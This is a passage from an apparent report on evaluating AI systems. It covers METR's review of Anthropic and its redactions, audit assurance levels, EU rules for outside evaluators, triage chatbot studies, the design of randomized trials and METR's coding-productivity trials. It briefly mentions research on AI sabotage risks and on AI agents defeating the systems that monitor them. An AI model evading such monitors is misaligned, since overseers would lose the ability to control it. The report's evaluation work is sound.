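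That is a serious reason, since rapid acceleration was the danger METR was investigating, but readers cannot tell how well it applies to each redaction. Anthropic also had commercial reasons for secrecy. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of material is missing. The evidence it could discuss is less decisive than its conclusion. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. A reader with only this evidence could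 accept that progress had sped up but doubt that it had doubled.

#### How independent was METR?

METR had strong financial independence from Anthropic. It took no payment from the company, although it used free access to Anthropic's models. METR is funded mainly by donations and does not accept them from employees of leading AI companies. It disclosed that one team member had a conflict of interest, having discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

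METR had less control over which questions it investigated. It had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR could report the decision but not reverse it. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

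Its publication terms had recently been weaker still. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. Even an unused veto can matter, because reviewers may soften a draft to avoid it. There is some evidence that METR's reviewers do not, since in May METR (2026) published its view that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic later gave METR more access.

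Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. METR itself had disclosed these ties. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had cited the supervisors that regulators place inside banks as a precedent for evaluators inside AI companies. Gyges objects that those supervisors have legal authority over the bank, whereas METR is in the building because Anthropic lets it in.

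The abandoned check on computing power, which came to light after Gyges wrote, supports that last objection. METR had no power to make Anthropic do anything. Its presence was still of some use, because it publicly corrected the impression that Anthropic's August report had given.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it may be too early to talk of auditing at all, because companies rarely make standardized claims that an outsider could verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, thinks safety standards cannot develop while everyone has to rely on an evaluator's opaque judgement. On that view, the redactions prevented outsiders from checking one estimate and also kept other researchers from criticising METR's methods and improving on them. *AI R&D Is Accelerating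 Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts the redactions as a condition of getting a report and suggests that the US Congress should subpoena the redacted material.

### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much to rely on an audit's findings. A finding such as "we found no serious problems" could come from a short review of public documents or a year of unrestricted inspection. The paper defines auditing as rigorous outside verification of a leading developer's safety and security claims, together with an assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep and secure access to non-public information.

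| Level | What the auditors do | Prospects, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examine particular systems for a limited time, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
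| AAL-3 | Take still fewer of the company's statements on trust and examine more of its systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Check continuously, and thoroughly enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's work at Anthropic seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Its access to private data and staff fits AAL-2, but METR studied one question rather than the company's risks as a whole, and Anthropic could withdraw part of the inquiry.

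Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait for a period before moving to a company they had audited. People moving from a company to its auditor would have to do the same. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Each finding would come with conditions and would lapse when they no longer held, for example after a major change to the model. Several contributors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that evaluate AI companies and could gain work if auditing became normal.

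A high assurance level means that the company is unlikely to have misled the auditors, but the auditors may still have asked the wrong question. If the maker of the hypothetical clinic assistant claims that it gets 92 per cent of written cases right, an AAL-4 audit could confirm that score beyond reasonable doubt without showing that patients benefit.

### Legal duties and protections

Developers usually decide whether to give outside evaluators access. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for *systemic risks*, which are harms on a very large scale, but it allows the companies to do this themselves. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further and calls for outside evaluation. Companies can sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act.

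Under the chapter on safety and security, signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test a model. A company can skip the independent testing only if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the full process, or if the company searched early and found no qualified evaluators. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

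The Code also covers evaluators' power to access models and publish results, which the engineering categories cover only briefly. As part of monitoring after release, signatories promise to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, including to versions with few safeguards. They agree not to train on the evaluators' test questions without permission, and not to retaliate against people who test a model and publish their findings. In return, evaluators must meet conditions such as not deliberately misusing users' confidential data.

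The company still chooses its evaluators and may pay them, so under the Code it could choose a lenient auditor, which Brundage and colleagues want to prevent. A company can also refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did, and try to show by other means that it complies with the Act. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce the duties behind the Code from August 2026, so it is too early to tell how strictly it will interpret words like "adequate" and "qualified". California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, is weaker on this point. It requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to involve any.

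People who test a model without the developer's agreement have less protection. Companies' terms of service often forbid probing that uncovers failures, and a company can close the account of a researcher who tries it. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a *safe harbour*, in which companies would promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Reuel and colleagues recommend similar protection for developers who honestly report bad results about their own models, because fear of lawsuits and bad publicity discourages them from publishing those results.

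### The case for evaluating from inside

Developers have advantages as evaluators because they know how a system works, which settings bring out its best performance and where it has failed before. An outsider who runs an agent with poor supporting software may conclude that it cannot do something it does easily when its developer runs it. In a test of dangerous abilities, underestimating the system this way could be worse than a developer's bias.

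Familiarity with a system can also hide its flaws, though, because people who share a design's assumptions are badly placed to notice when one is wrong. The handbook of NASA's programme for independent software checks says that problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station were found well into operations, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both. It credits new tools and new perspectives with finding such problems. The programme has an interest in showing its own value, and the passage gives no count of what the original engineers would have missed. Outsiders can use the developer's knowledge and still make their own judgements. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors in a draft, while the auditors kept control of the conclusions.

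Developers can also evaluate their systems faster than outsiders can. A developer can test a new version overnight, while METR needed eleven weeks to answer one question about Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues accept that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose examining slow-changing things such as governance in depth from time to time, reviewing major releases as they happen, and monitoring the rest automatically. None of this is necessary for tuning. The maker of the clinic assistant needs to know by morning whether last night's change helped. The decision to put the assistant in front of patients can usually wait for a slower check, although if the assistant does save lives, some patients may die because of the delay.

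The hardest objection is that every outsider who holds a developer's secrets is another target for thieves. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March. It also disclosed that others had tried and failed in May to reach internal data through a part of its systems that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group got sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

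Anthropic itself does not treat secrecy as a reason to keep evaluators out, and offers them deep access as a substitute for publishing. To reduce the risk of leaks, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss under a code name. Evaluators can also read the most sensitive material on the company's premises. Companies in other industries already show secrets to financial auditors and to security testers hired to break into their systems. Secrecy is therefore a good reason to choose evaluators carefully and limit what they take away, but not to exclude them.

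### What independent evaluators mostly study

Independent evaluators who work closely with the leading developers mostly study dangerous abilities and loss of control. Apart from some research on programmers' productivity, METR has published reviews of sabotage risks, attempts to defeat the systems that monitor AI agents, and tests of new models before release. Reuel and colleagues considered reports that METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had produced with developers, but excluded them because they dealt with subjects such as biological weapons. Every signatory of the EU Code has to examine similar systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation.

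This focus is reasonable for harms too severe to discover through experience, but it leaves ordinary benefits and harms for others to evaluate. The academic studies that Reuel and colleagues scored do not cover these well. They examined models apart from any particular use, so effects on jobs, trust or inequality fell outside the comparison. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to consider harms that emerge as people use AI, such as addiction and self-harm, but only as part of an audit of what the company does about them.

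The managers of the invented clinic network are therefore unlikely to find an independent report on whether the assistant helps patients. But they have an advantage over METR, because the clinics hold the appointment and referral records and can let a university study what happens to patients without asking the developer for its data. The developer still decides which version of the assistant is running, so the contract should require it to announce any change during the study. Once the managers have bought the assistant and praised it to their board, they also have reasons to prefer a good result, so the university should make sure that they cannot stop it from publishing a bad one.

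## Defining the outcome, the comparison and the context of use

Before the university can study the hypothetical clinic assistant, it has to agree with the managers on what to measure. "The assistant helps patients" is too vague, because in the same month the assistant might cut calls to reception, please most of its users and delay treatment for people with appendicitis. Supporters and critics could then both cite accurate results for opposite conclusions.

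### Starting from the claim

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recommends what it calls claim-centred evaluation, in which the evaluator first states the claim or decision and then works out what evidence it needs. Evaluators often start instead with whatever data the software already records.

Companies testing self-driving cars in California reported how often the automated driving disengaged and how many miles the cars had covered. Disengagements per mile can be a misleading measure of safety, because a company that tests on quiet roads can get a lower rate than a better rival that tests in city traffic. Crash counts can also mislead, because a company whose cars drive more miles has more chances to crash. An analysis of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars dealt with this by comparing their crashes per mile with figures for human drivers.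 Its conclusion applies only to the kinds of roads and conditions in which those cars drove.

Lin and colleagues also advise planning the evaluation before launch, because nobody can recover information the system never recorded. If the hypothetical assistant keeps no record of patients who abandon a conversation, the university will never know how many of them were seriously ill.

A claim can also be broader than the evidence for it. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examine GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions. They find that a high score largely supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but is weaker evidence about other sciences and hardly any evidence of general reasoning ability. Likewise, the invented assistant's 92 per cent supports only a claim about written cases.

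### Asking the people who will live with the system

The managers may not know which effects matter most in their own clinics. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a way to find out before anyone chooses a metric. The method, *context specification*, turns people's scattered hopes and worries about a system into defined things an evaluator can observe.

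The evaluators first list the people involved, the system's purpose, the limits on time and money, and the relevant documents and rules. They then interview staff and other people the system affects, group their concerns under clear definitions, and connect each concern to something observable. A language model can summarise the documents, but evaluators usually have to talk to people to learn about time pressure and unofficial workarounds. Finally, they write a Context Brief that records how the work is done, where people make decisions, what remains uncertain, and which questions require observation in real use.

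The paper's hypothetical example is a railway operator with 1,000 employees that wants software to rank job applicants. Its staff ask whether the tool will save time or create rework, and the evaluators define this as a question about productivity. The brief also describes *linking mechanisms*, the ways the system's behaviour could affect people. For example, busy recruiters may trust the top-ranked candidates by default, so the ranking could determine whose applications they read properly. Testing the ranking on old applications would not show whether this happens. The evaluators would need to know how often recruiters overrule the software and whether anyone records it.

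In the invented clinics, a receptionist might mention that she no longer calls back patients the assistant has told to rest at home. Wrong advice would then do more harm than before, but this change would not be visible in the assistant's answers.

Holmes and colleagues have not yet tested the process in a real organisation, and there is no evidence yet that it leads to better evaluations. They acknowledge that many organisations lack the skills and up-to-date documents it requires. The process may still be worth trying, because a few weeks of interviews take much less time than a year-long study of the wrong outcome.

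### A specification for the clinic assistant

After the interviews, the managers and the university might agree on the following plan. All the details are invented.

| Step | What they agree |
|---|---|
| Whose outcome | Everyone who contacts a clinic about a new health problem, whether or not they use the assistant |
| Decision | Whether to renew the contract in a year, which the managers will do only if the main result improves by at least 3 percentage points without serious new harm |
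| Expected chain of causes | Patients describe their symptoms, get the right advice, believe it and find care available, so clinicians see urgent cases sooner |
| Primary outcome | The share of patients with an urgent problem whom a clinician examines within four hours |
| Harms | Urgent patients advised to wait, deaths and emergency admissions, needless emergency visits, longer waits for people who phone |
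| Comparator | The present service, in which receptionists answer the phone and a nurse calls back |
| Time horizon | Four hours for the primary outcome, 14 days for each patient's harms, and a year for the study as a whole |
| Subgroups | Children under five, people over 75, and patients writing in a second language |
| Version | The model, instructions and safety rules in place on the first day, with a dated record of any change |

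The evaluation includes everyone who contacts a clinic because the assistant can affect people who never open it. If it fills the same-day appointments with worried but healthy users, an older patient who phones may have to wait until the next day. The chain of causes helps the university interpret a disappointing result. If patients get good advice and follow it but still wait, the clinics may need more appointments rather than a better model.

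The *primary outcome* is the one result on which the decision will mainly depend. The university names it and the subgroups in advance, so that nobody can pick out a lucky result afterwards. It must also decide which patients count as urgent. If it counted only the urgent problems that the clinics discovered, a patient whom the assistant wrongly kept at home would be missing from the data, and the mistake would make the result look better. Doctors who don't know which service a patient was offered should therefore review records from the clinics and local hospitals, and judge how urgent each problem was at first contact.

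Harms need separate measures because opposite errors can cancel out in an average. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) uses urgency levels from 1 to 4 and subtracts the correct level from the chatbot's. If a chatbot rates one patient a level too high and another a level too low, its average error is zero, so the study also reports the size of errors regardless of direction. Its main measure is *emergency under-triage*, the share of emergencies that a chatbot rates as less urgent. A chatbot could score perfectly on this measure by sending everyone to hospital, so the invented plan also counts needless emergency visits.

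The *comparator* is what would be done without the system, and choosing a different one can reverse the result. The invented assistant may be better than an unanswered phone at night but worse than a nurse during the day. The managers are considering replacing their present service, so that service is the right comparator for them. A charity working where there are no clinics would need a different comparator.

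The time horizon can also change the result. In the first month, patients may follow the assistant's advice because it is new. By the tenth month, some may have learned that mentioning chest pain gets them a call from a nurse, which may leave the nurses too busy to call patients who really have chest pain.

### What "effect" means

The invented plan now contains everything needed to define the assistant's effect. For each urgent patient there are two possible outcomes. *Y*(1) is the outcome if the network offers the assistant, and *Y*(0) is the outcome under the comparator. Each equals 1 if a clinician examines the patient within four hours and 0 otherwise. The effect on that patient is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), and the average effect is

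average of [*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)] over all urgent patients.

Suppose the invented network has 1,000 urgent patients in a year. Clinicians would see 700 of them in time with or without the assistant, 80 only with it, 30 only without it, and 190 in neither case. The assistant raises the number seen in time from 730 to 780, an average effect of 5 percentage points, but it also delays care for the 30 patients who would have been seen in time only without it.

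No study can identify those 30, because each patient experiences only one of the two services and the outcome under the other is unknown. Researchers can estimate the average effect by comparing groups of patients who are alike in other respects, which random assignment makes possible. They can do the same within a subgroup if it is large enough. An average effect of 5 points is therefore compatible with harm to some patients, and the separate measures of harm are partly meant to show how serious that harm might be.

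### Why before and after may not be enough

A simpler approach is to compare people before and after they start using a system. Mondal and Bhardwaj, who described how average scores can hide failures, define a system's *utility* in this form:

utility = capability after − capability before.

Capability here is a list of measures, such as the quality of someone's decisions and how much they remember later. Mondal and Bhardwaj keep these measures separate and calculate them for each group of users, goal and setting. In their hypothetical example of a company introducing a coding assistant, utility is +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security review.

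They call utility a counterfactual change, meaning a difference from what would otherwise have happened, but they allow two meanings of "before". It can be what the user could do without help at the same later time, which makes the formula a version of *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). It can also be what the user could do before ever using the system, which they recommend for studying lasting changes. With *B* for that earlier level, the second meaning gives

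*Y*(1) − *B* = [*Y*(1) − *Y*(0)] + [*Y*(0) − *B*].

The first bracket is the effect of the system, and the second is the change that would have happened without it. A before-and-after difference equals the effect only if the second bracket is zero.

In the clinics, a simple before-and-after comparison would probably mislead. Suppose clinicians see 60 per cent of urgent patients in time in January, before the launch, and 72 per cent in June. If the end of the flu season alone would have raised the June figure to 69 per cent, the assistant's effect was 3 points, not the full 12-point difference. Patients' own reports would mislead in a similar way, because people tend to seek advice when they feel worst and many would have recovered anyway.

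The error can hide a loss. Suppose a junior programmer works with a coding assistant for a year, and her score on a test taken without AI rises from 50 to 55. Utility is +5 if "before" means the start of the year. But if a year of practice without the assistant would have raised her score to 65, the assistant's effect on her skill was −10.

A before-and-after comparison is reasonable when the outcome has been stable for a long time and the change is immediate. If a clerk has taken ten minutes to complete the same form for years and takes two on the day new software arrives, the software is very likely the reason. For most effects on health or learning, evaluators need some evidence of what would have happened without the system.

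The first meaning of "before" also has a limit, because the realistic alternative to an AI system is rarely a person with no help. For the invented network, the alternative is a receptionist and a nurse.

### Four levels of evaluation

Few organisations can study patients' outcomes every time they change a product. In 2025, the Agency Fund, the Center for Global Development and the research centre J-PAL published a framework for charities and governments in poorer countries. It divides evaluation into four levels, and the Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) sets out a minimum for each. The last column applies the framework to the invented assistant.

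| Level | Question | Minimum evaluation | Clinic assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the AI system perform as intended? | Expert review of answers to 30–50 typical requests, with pass marks that include safety | Scores on written cases |
| 2. Product | Do people use it and come back? | Records of first and repeated use, interviews, and tests of improvements | Share of patients who finish a conversation |
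| 3. User | Does it change what people think, feel and do? | A measure of behaviour, a short survey and an early warning of harm | Share who follow the advice |
| 4. Impact | Does it improve people's lives? | A comparison group of adequate size, control over versions, and cost data | Urgent patients seen within four hours |

Only the fourth level shows whether the product improves its intended outcome. The first two mostly serve tuning, and the third checks the causal steps leading to that outcome. A measure that suits one kind of product can mislead when applied to another. Repeated use is a good sign for a tutoring program, but a patient who keeps returning to the clinic assistant may be anxious, or still ill because the first advice was wrong.

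Organisations that build such tools don't work through the levels in order. Those interviewed for *How AI evaluation works in practice* (Fuletra and You, 2026) began with whatever uncertainty worried them most. Cliniva, which provides primary health care for women, took a rough WhatsApp chatbot straight to users to see whether they wanted it. Several teams also found the second and third levels hard to separate. If people stop using a tool, the cause may be a confusing screen, a poor answer or a mistaken idea of what the tool is for.

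J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* advises funders not to demand impact evaluations too early. This makes sense for a product that may change a lot within three months, but early users can still be harmed. The invented network could wait until the assistant is stable to measure its benefits, but it should check for missed emergencies from the first patient.

A result for one version of a product may not hold for the next. The Center for Global Development recommends testing one frozen version or a small number of labelled ones, and keeping a comparison group without the product. IDinsight, a research organisation that helped to write the playbook, suggests starting with an impact evaluation, then running quicker tests of each change until the product, its users or the world have changed enough to justify another impact evaluation.

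### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

Independent evaluators, like developers, can leave out the context of use. An independent study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues, found that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (51.6 per cent). The finding drew wide attention.

Those 64 answers covered only a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The researchers wrote each case with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an additional test with stroke, meningitis and two other textbook emergencies, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 answers. One of the journal's peer reviewers objected that the 16 variations of each case mostly had little effect on the answers, so the study's 960 responses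 were not really 960 separate tests.

The prompt also differed from an ordinary conversation. It required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one letter, from A for monitoring at home to D for going to the emergency room now, even if it would normally have asked a question. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the reviewers that they had no data from real use and needed standard cases to isolate the effect of each variation. They expected ChatGPT Health to do no better with the incomplete messages that real patients write.

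An early version of *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, from March 2026, seemed to show that triage failures were largely due to the prompt. It tested five other models on 17 new scenarios. Accuracy was 63.6 per cent with exam-style prompts and 70.1 per cent with natural messages. On an asthma case, three of the models recommended emergency care at most 24 per cent of the time when they had to choose a lettered answer, but every time when they answered in their own words.

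When the researchers later ran the original 60 cases on six models, the result reversed, and natural messages with free-text answers did slightly worse than the original prompts. They withdrew their general claim that natural conversation improves the models' performance. On the four emergency cases, the share of answers scored as not urgent enough depended heavily on the format.

| Format | Emergencies scored as under-triaged |
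|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 17% |
| Natural message, answer in free text | 50% |
| Natural message, answer by letter | 21% |

Much of the difference may come from scoring. When given only symptoms, the models typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and often to go to the emergency room if a home test came out badly. Two language models had to assign this advice a letter, and they scored it as C, which means seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. A doctor who checked a sample of the answers also disagreed with the original study that the asthma case clearly required the emergency room. But each format produced new answers, so it is unclear how much the advice itself changed.

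The original study found that between January 9 and 11, 2026, under that prompt, ChatGPT Health often advised waiting a day or two for two conditions that the study's doctors considered emergencies. This gave OpenAI good reason to investigate, but it cannot show that the product misses half of its users' emergencies, because two conditions don't represent all emergencies and nobody knows how many people consult it during one. OpenAI says that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026), but people may still use it that way.

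The replication supports the claim that error rates depend on how testers phrase the question and score the answer. It doesn't clear ChatGPT Health, which the researchers could not test because it was unavailable in their region. Error rates also vary with the model and the illness. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three newer models on questions about breathing problems and found under-triage in 8, 16 and 22 per cent of high-risk answers.

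According to the replication, the most important missing experiment is one that lets a model ask questions and gives it scripted replies before scoring its advice. That would test the chatbot more realistically, but it would still have no patients and no comparator. A comparator is needed because the effect of advice depends on what people would have done without it. Advice to see a doctor today could save a child whose parents would otherwise have waited until after the weekend, but it could harm a child whose parents were about to call an ambulance.

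## Randomized trials of AI systems in use

The university wants to know how the invented assistant affects the clinic network's patients. It can't find out just by comparing patients who use the assistant with patients who phone. The users are probably younger and better at typing, and they may be less ill, so their outcomes would differ even if the assistant had no effect.

A randomized trial assigns patients at random to receive the AI system or not. Assignment is therefore unrelated to a patient's age, illness or temperament, so the two groups will be alike on average, even in traits that nobody recorded. The groups can still differ by chance, but statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce, and that difference shrinks as the groups grow. If the groups' outcomes differ by much more than that, the system is probably the reason.

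Random assignment supports a fair comparison only among people who enter the trial and stay in it. They may still differ from people who refuse to take part, and the comparison becomes less reliable if more people drop out of one group than the other.

### Tasks, people, clinics or start dates

The university has to choose what to assign at random. The smallest unit is a single task; for example, a programmer might fix one bug with AI and the next without it. Because the same person works both ways, differences in skill between people mostly cancel out, and a few participants can provide a lot of information. The design works badly when experience carries over from one task to the next. A doctor who learns from an AI warning on Monday may remember it on Tuesday, when the AI is off.

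Assigning people avoids that problem, but the groups may still affect each other. Suppose the network offers the assistant to half its patients. If they take most of the same-day appointments, the other half will wait longer, and the trial will exaggerate the assistant's benefit.

In a *cluster trial*, researchers randomly assign whole groups, such as clinics, to use the assistant or not. Each clinic's result covers all its patients, including those who phone, so it includes the assistant's effect on the queue. Cluster trials need many more patients than trials that assign patients individually.

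A *stepped-wedge trial* gives the system to every clinic eventually and assigns the start dates at random. The table shows an invented plan.

| | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Present service | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant |
| Group B | Present service | Present service | Assistant | Assistant |
| Group C | Present service | Present service | Present service | Assistant |

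Managers often like this design because every clinic eventually gets the assistant and they can train staff in stages. But more clinics have the assistant as the year goes on, so the end of the flu season could look like a benefit of the assistant. The university therefore has to compare clinics with and without the assistant in the same months, and it can do this directly only from April to September. If the developer replaces the model in August, group C will never use the old version.

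In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run experiments on how AI affects people's performance. The solutions they collected include phased introductions. An organisation that already plans to introduce a system in stages only needs to randomise the order.

### Counting everyone and planning the analysis

Some patients offered the assistant will phone instead. The university should still count them in the assistant's group, which researchers call *intention-to-treat* analysis. Suppose, for example, that the assistant has no effect on errors. In each group of 1,000 patients, 600 are comfortable with typing, and 5 per cent of them choose the wrong level of care, compared with 17.5 per cent of the other 400. The error rate is therefore 10 per cent in both groups. If only the 600 comfortable patients use the assistant and the university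 compares them with the whole of the other group, the assistant will appear to halve the error rate.

Counting everyone, including people who don't use the assistant, gives the effect of offering it, which is what the managers need for their decision. The effect on people who use it may be larger. If 60 per cent of patients use it and it lowers their error rate by 5 percentage points, offering it lowers the error rate across all patients by 3 points.

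The university should also publish its primary outcome, sample size and method of analysis before it sees any results, which is called *preregistration*. Readers can then discount the lucky results that often turn up on other outcomes. A team that measures 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless system has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one "statistically significant" effect at the usual 5 per cent level. Preregistration also leaves a public record of trials whose results never appear. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three were unlikely to be published because of commercial or security concerns.

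Medical journals expect reports of randomized trials to follow a checklist called CONSORT. Under CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension, researchers should also state which version of a system they tested, how they chose its inputs and handled poor ones, what skills its users needed, how its output contributed to decisions, and what errors it made. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya and follows this extension. It names the model (the May 2025 release of GPT-4o) and its settings, and the full instructions given to the model are public. Without these details, buyers could not tell whether the product on offer resembled the one in the trial.

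### Ideal and ordinary conditions

A trial under ideal conditions measures *efficacy*, which is what a system can do when people use it as intended on suitable work. A trial under ordinary conditions measures *effectiveness*, which also depends on whether people use the system and whether it fits their job.

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) comes close to the ideal. Programmers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, some with GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding tool. Those with the tool finished 56 per cent faster. But the task was self-contained, and Copilot's training data probably included many similar servers. Most professional programmers spend their time changing large existing programs, where the result may not hold.

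Trials under ideal conditions are still useful early on, because a system that doesn't help there is unlikely to help anywhere. A disappointing result under ordinary conditions is harder to interpret, since the system may be poor or people may have ignored good advice. Researchers can tell these two explanations apart only if they record what the system recommended and what people did.

### How many patients the clinic trial needs

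A trial's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates without and with the system. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power.

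The invented plan's primary outcome was the share of urgent patients a clinician examines within four hours. Detecting an improvement from 73 to 76 per cent takes about 3,300 urgent patients per group. At 1,000 urgent patients a year, the network would need more than six years to enroll both groups.

The university could instead count wrong urgency decisions among all patients, such as waiting at home with appendicitis or going to hospital with a cold. Suppose 10 per cent of patients now make a wrong decision and the managers hope for 8 per cent. The formula gives

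2.8² × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200 patients per group.

The university could recruit that many patients much sooner. It would still have to report missed emergencies separately, as in the original plan.

These figures assume that the university assigns individual patients. If it assigns clinics, patients at the same clinic will tend to have similar results because they share staff, opening hours and a neighbourhood, so each extra patient adds less information. The *intra-clinic correlation* measures this similarity as the share of the variation between patients that comes from differences between clinics. With *m* patients per clinic and a correlation of *ρ*, the university has to multiply the sample by

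1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*.

With 100 patients per clinic and a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is 2.98. The trial then needs about 9,600 patients, or 96 clinics, in each group.

Recruiting more patients at each clinic hardly helps. With 1,000 patients per clinic instead of 100, the trial would still need 68 clinics per group, and no number of patients could bring that below 64. Few networks have the 128 clinics that this minimum requires for two groups. The managers could run the trial with other networks, use a stepped-wedge design (which can need fewer clinics because each one also serves as its own comparison), or randomize individual patients instead of clinics and accept some distortion from the shared queue.

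Low use also increases the number of patients a trial needs. If only half the patients offered the assistant use it, a 2-point effect on users becomes a 1-point average effect across everyone offered it, and the individually randomized trial needs about 13,500 patients per group instead of 3,200.

Most experiments with AI are far smaller than this. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. A trial of the median size, with 55 people in each group, has 80 per cent power only for very large effects, such as a rise in the success rate from 50 to 75 per cent.

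### METR's trials of coding tools

METR dealt with the shortage of participants by randomizing tasks instead of developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first trial, in which 16 experienced developers worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average.

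Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on it. Some earlier trials had counted lines of code or submitted changes, which AI can increase by making programs wordier or by encouraging people to split their work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this by fixing the tasks before the toss and measuring how long each one took, including changes after review. The effect was

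average time with AI allowed / average time without AI − 1.

Developers expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24 per cent, but it increased that time by 19 per cent over 246 tasks averaging two hours each. After the study, they still believed that AI had saved them 20 per cent of their time. Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists forecasting 39 per cent and machine learning researchers 38 per cent.

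The developers reported their own times, although METR also had screen recordings, and they knew when they were using AI. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and more than half had never used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to experts working on mature projects with high standards. The trial is therefore weak evidence about programmers in general or today's tools, but much better evidence that people can misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

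#### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February (METR, 2026). A minus sign in the table means developers took less time when they could use AI.

| | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
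| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the trial didn't establish that AI saved time. But Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, warn that the estimates probably understate the benefit. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so the trial lost the people who expected the most from AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent said in surveys that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

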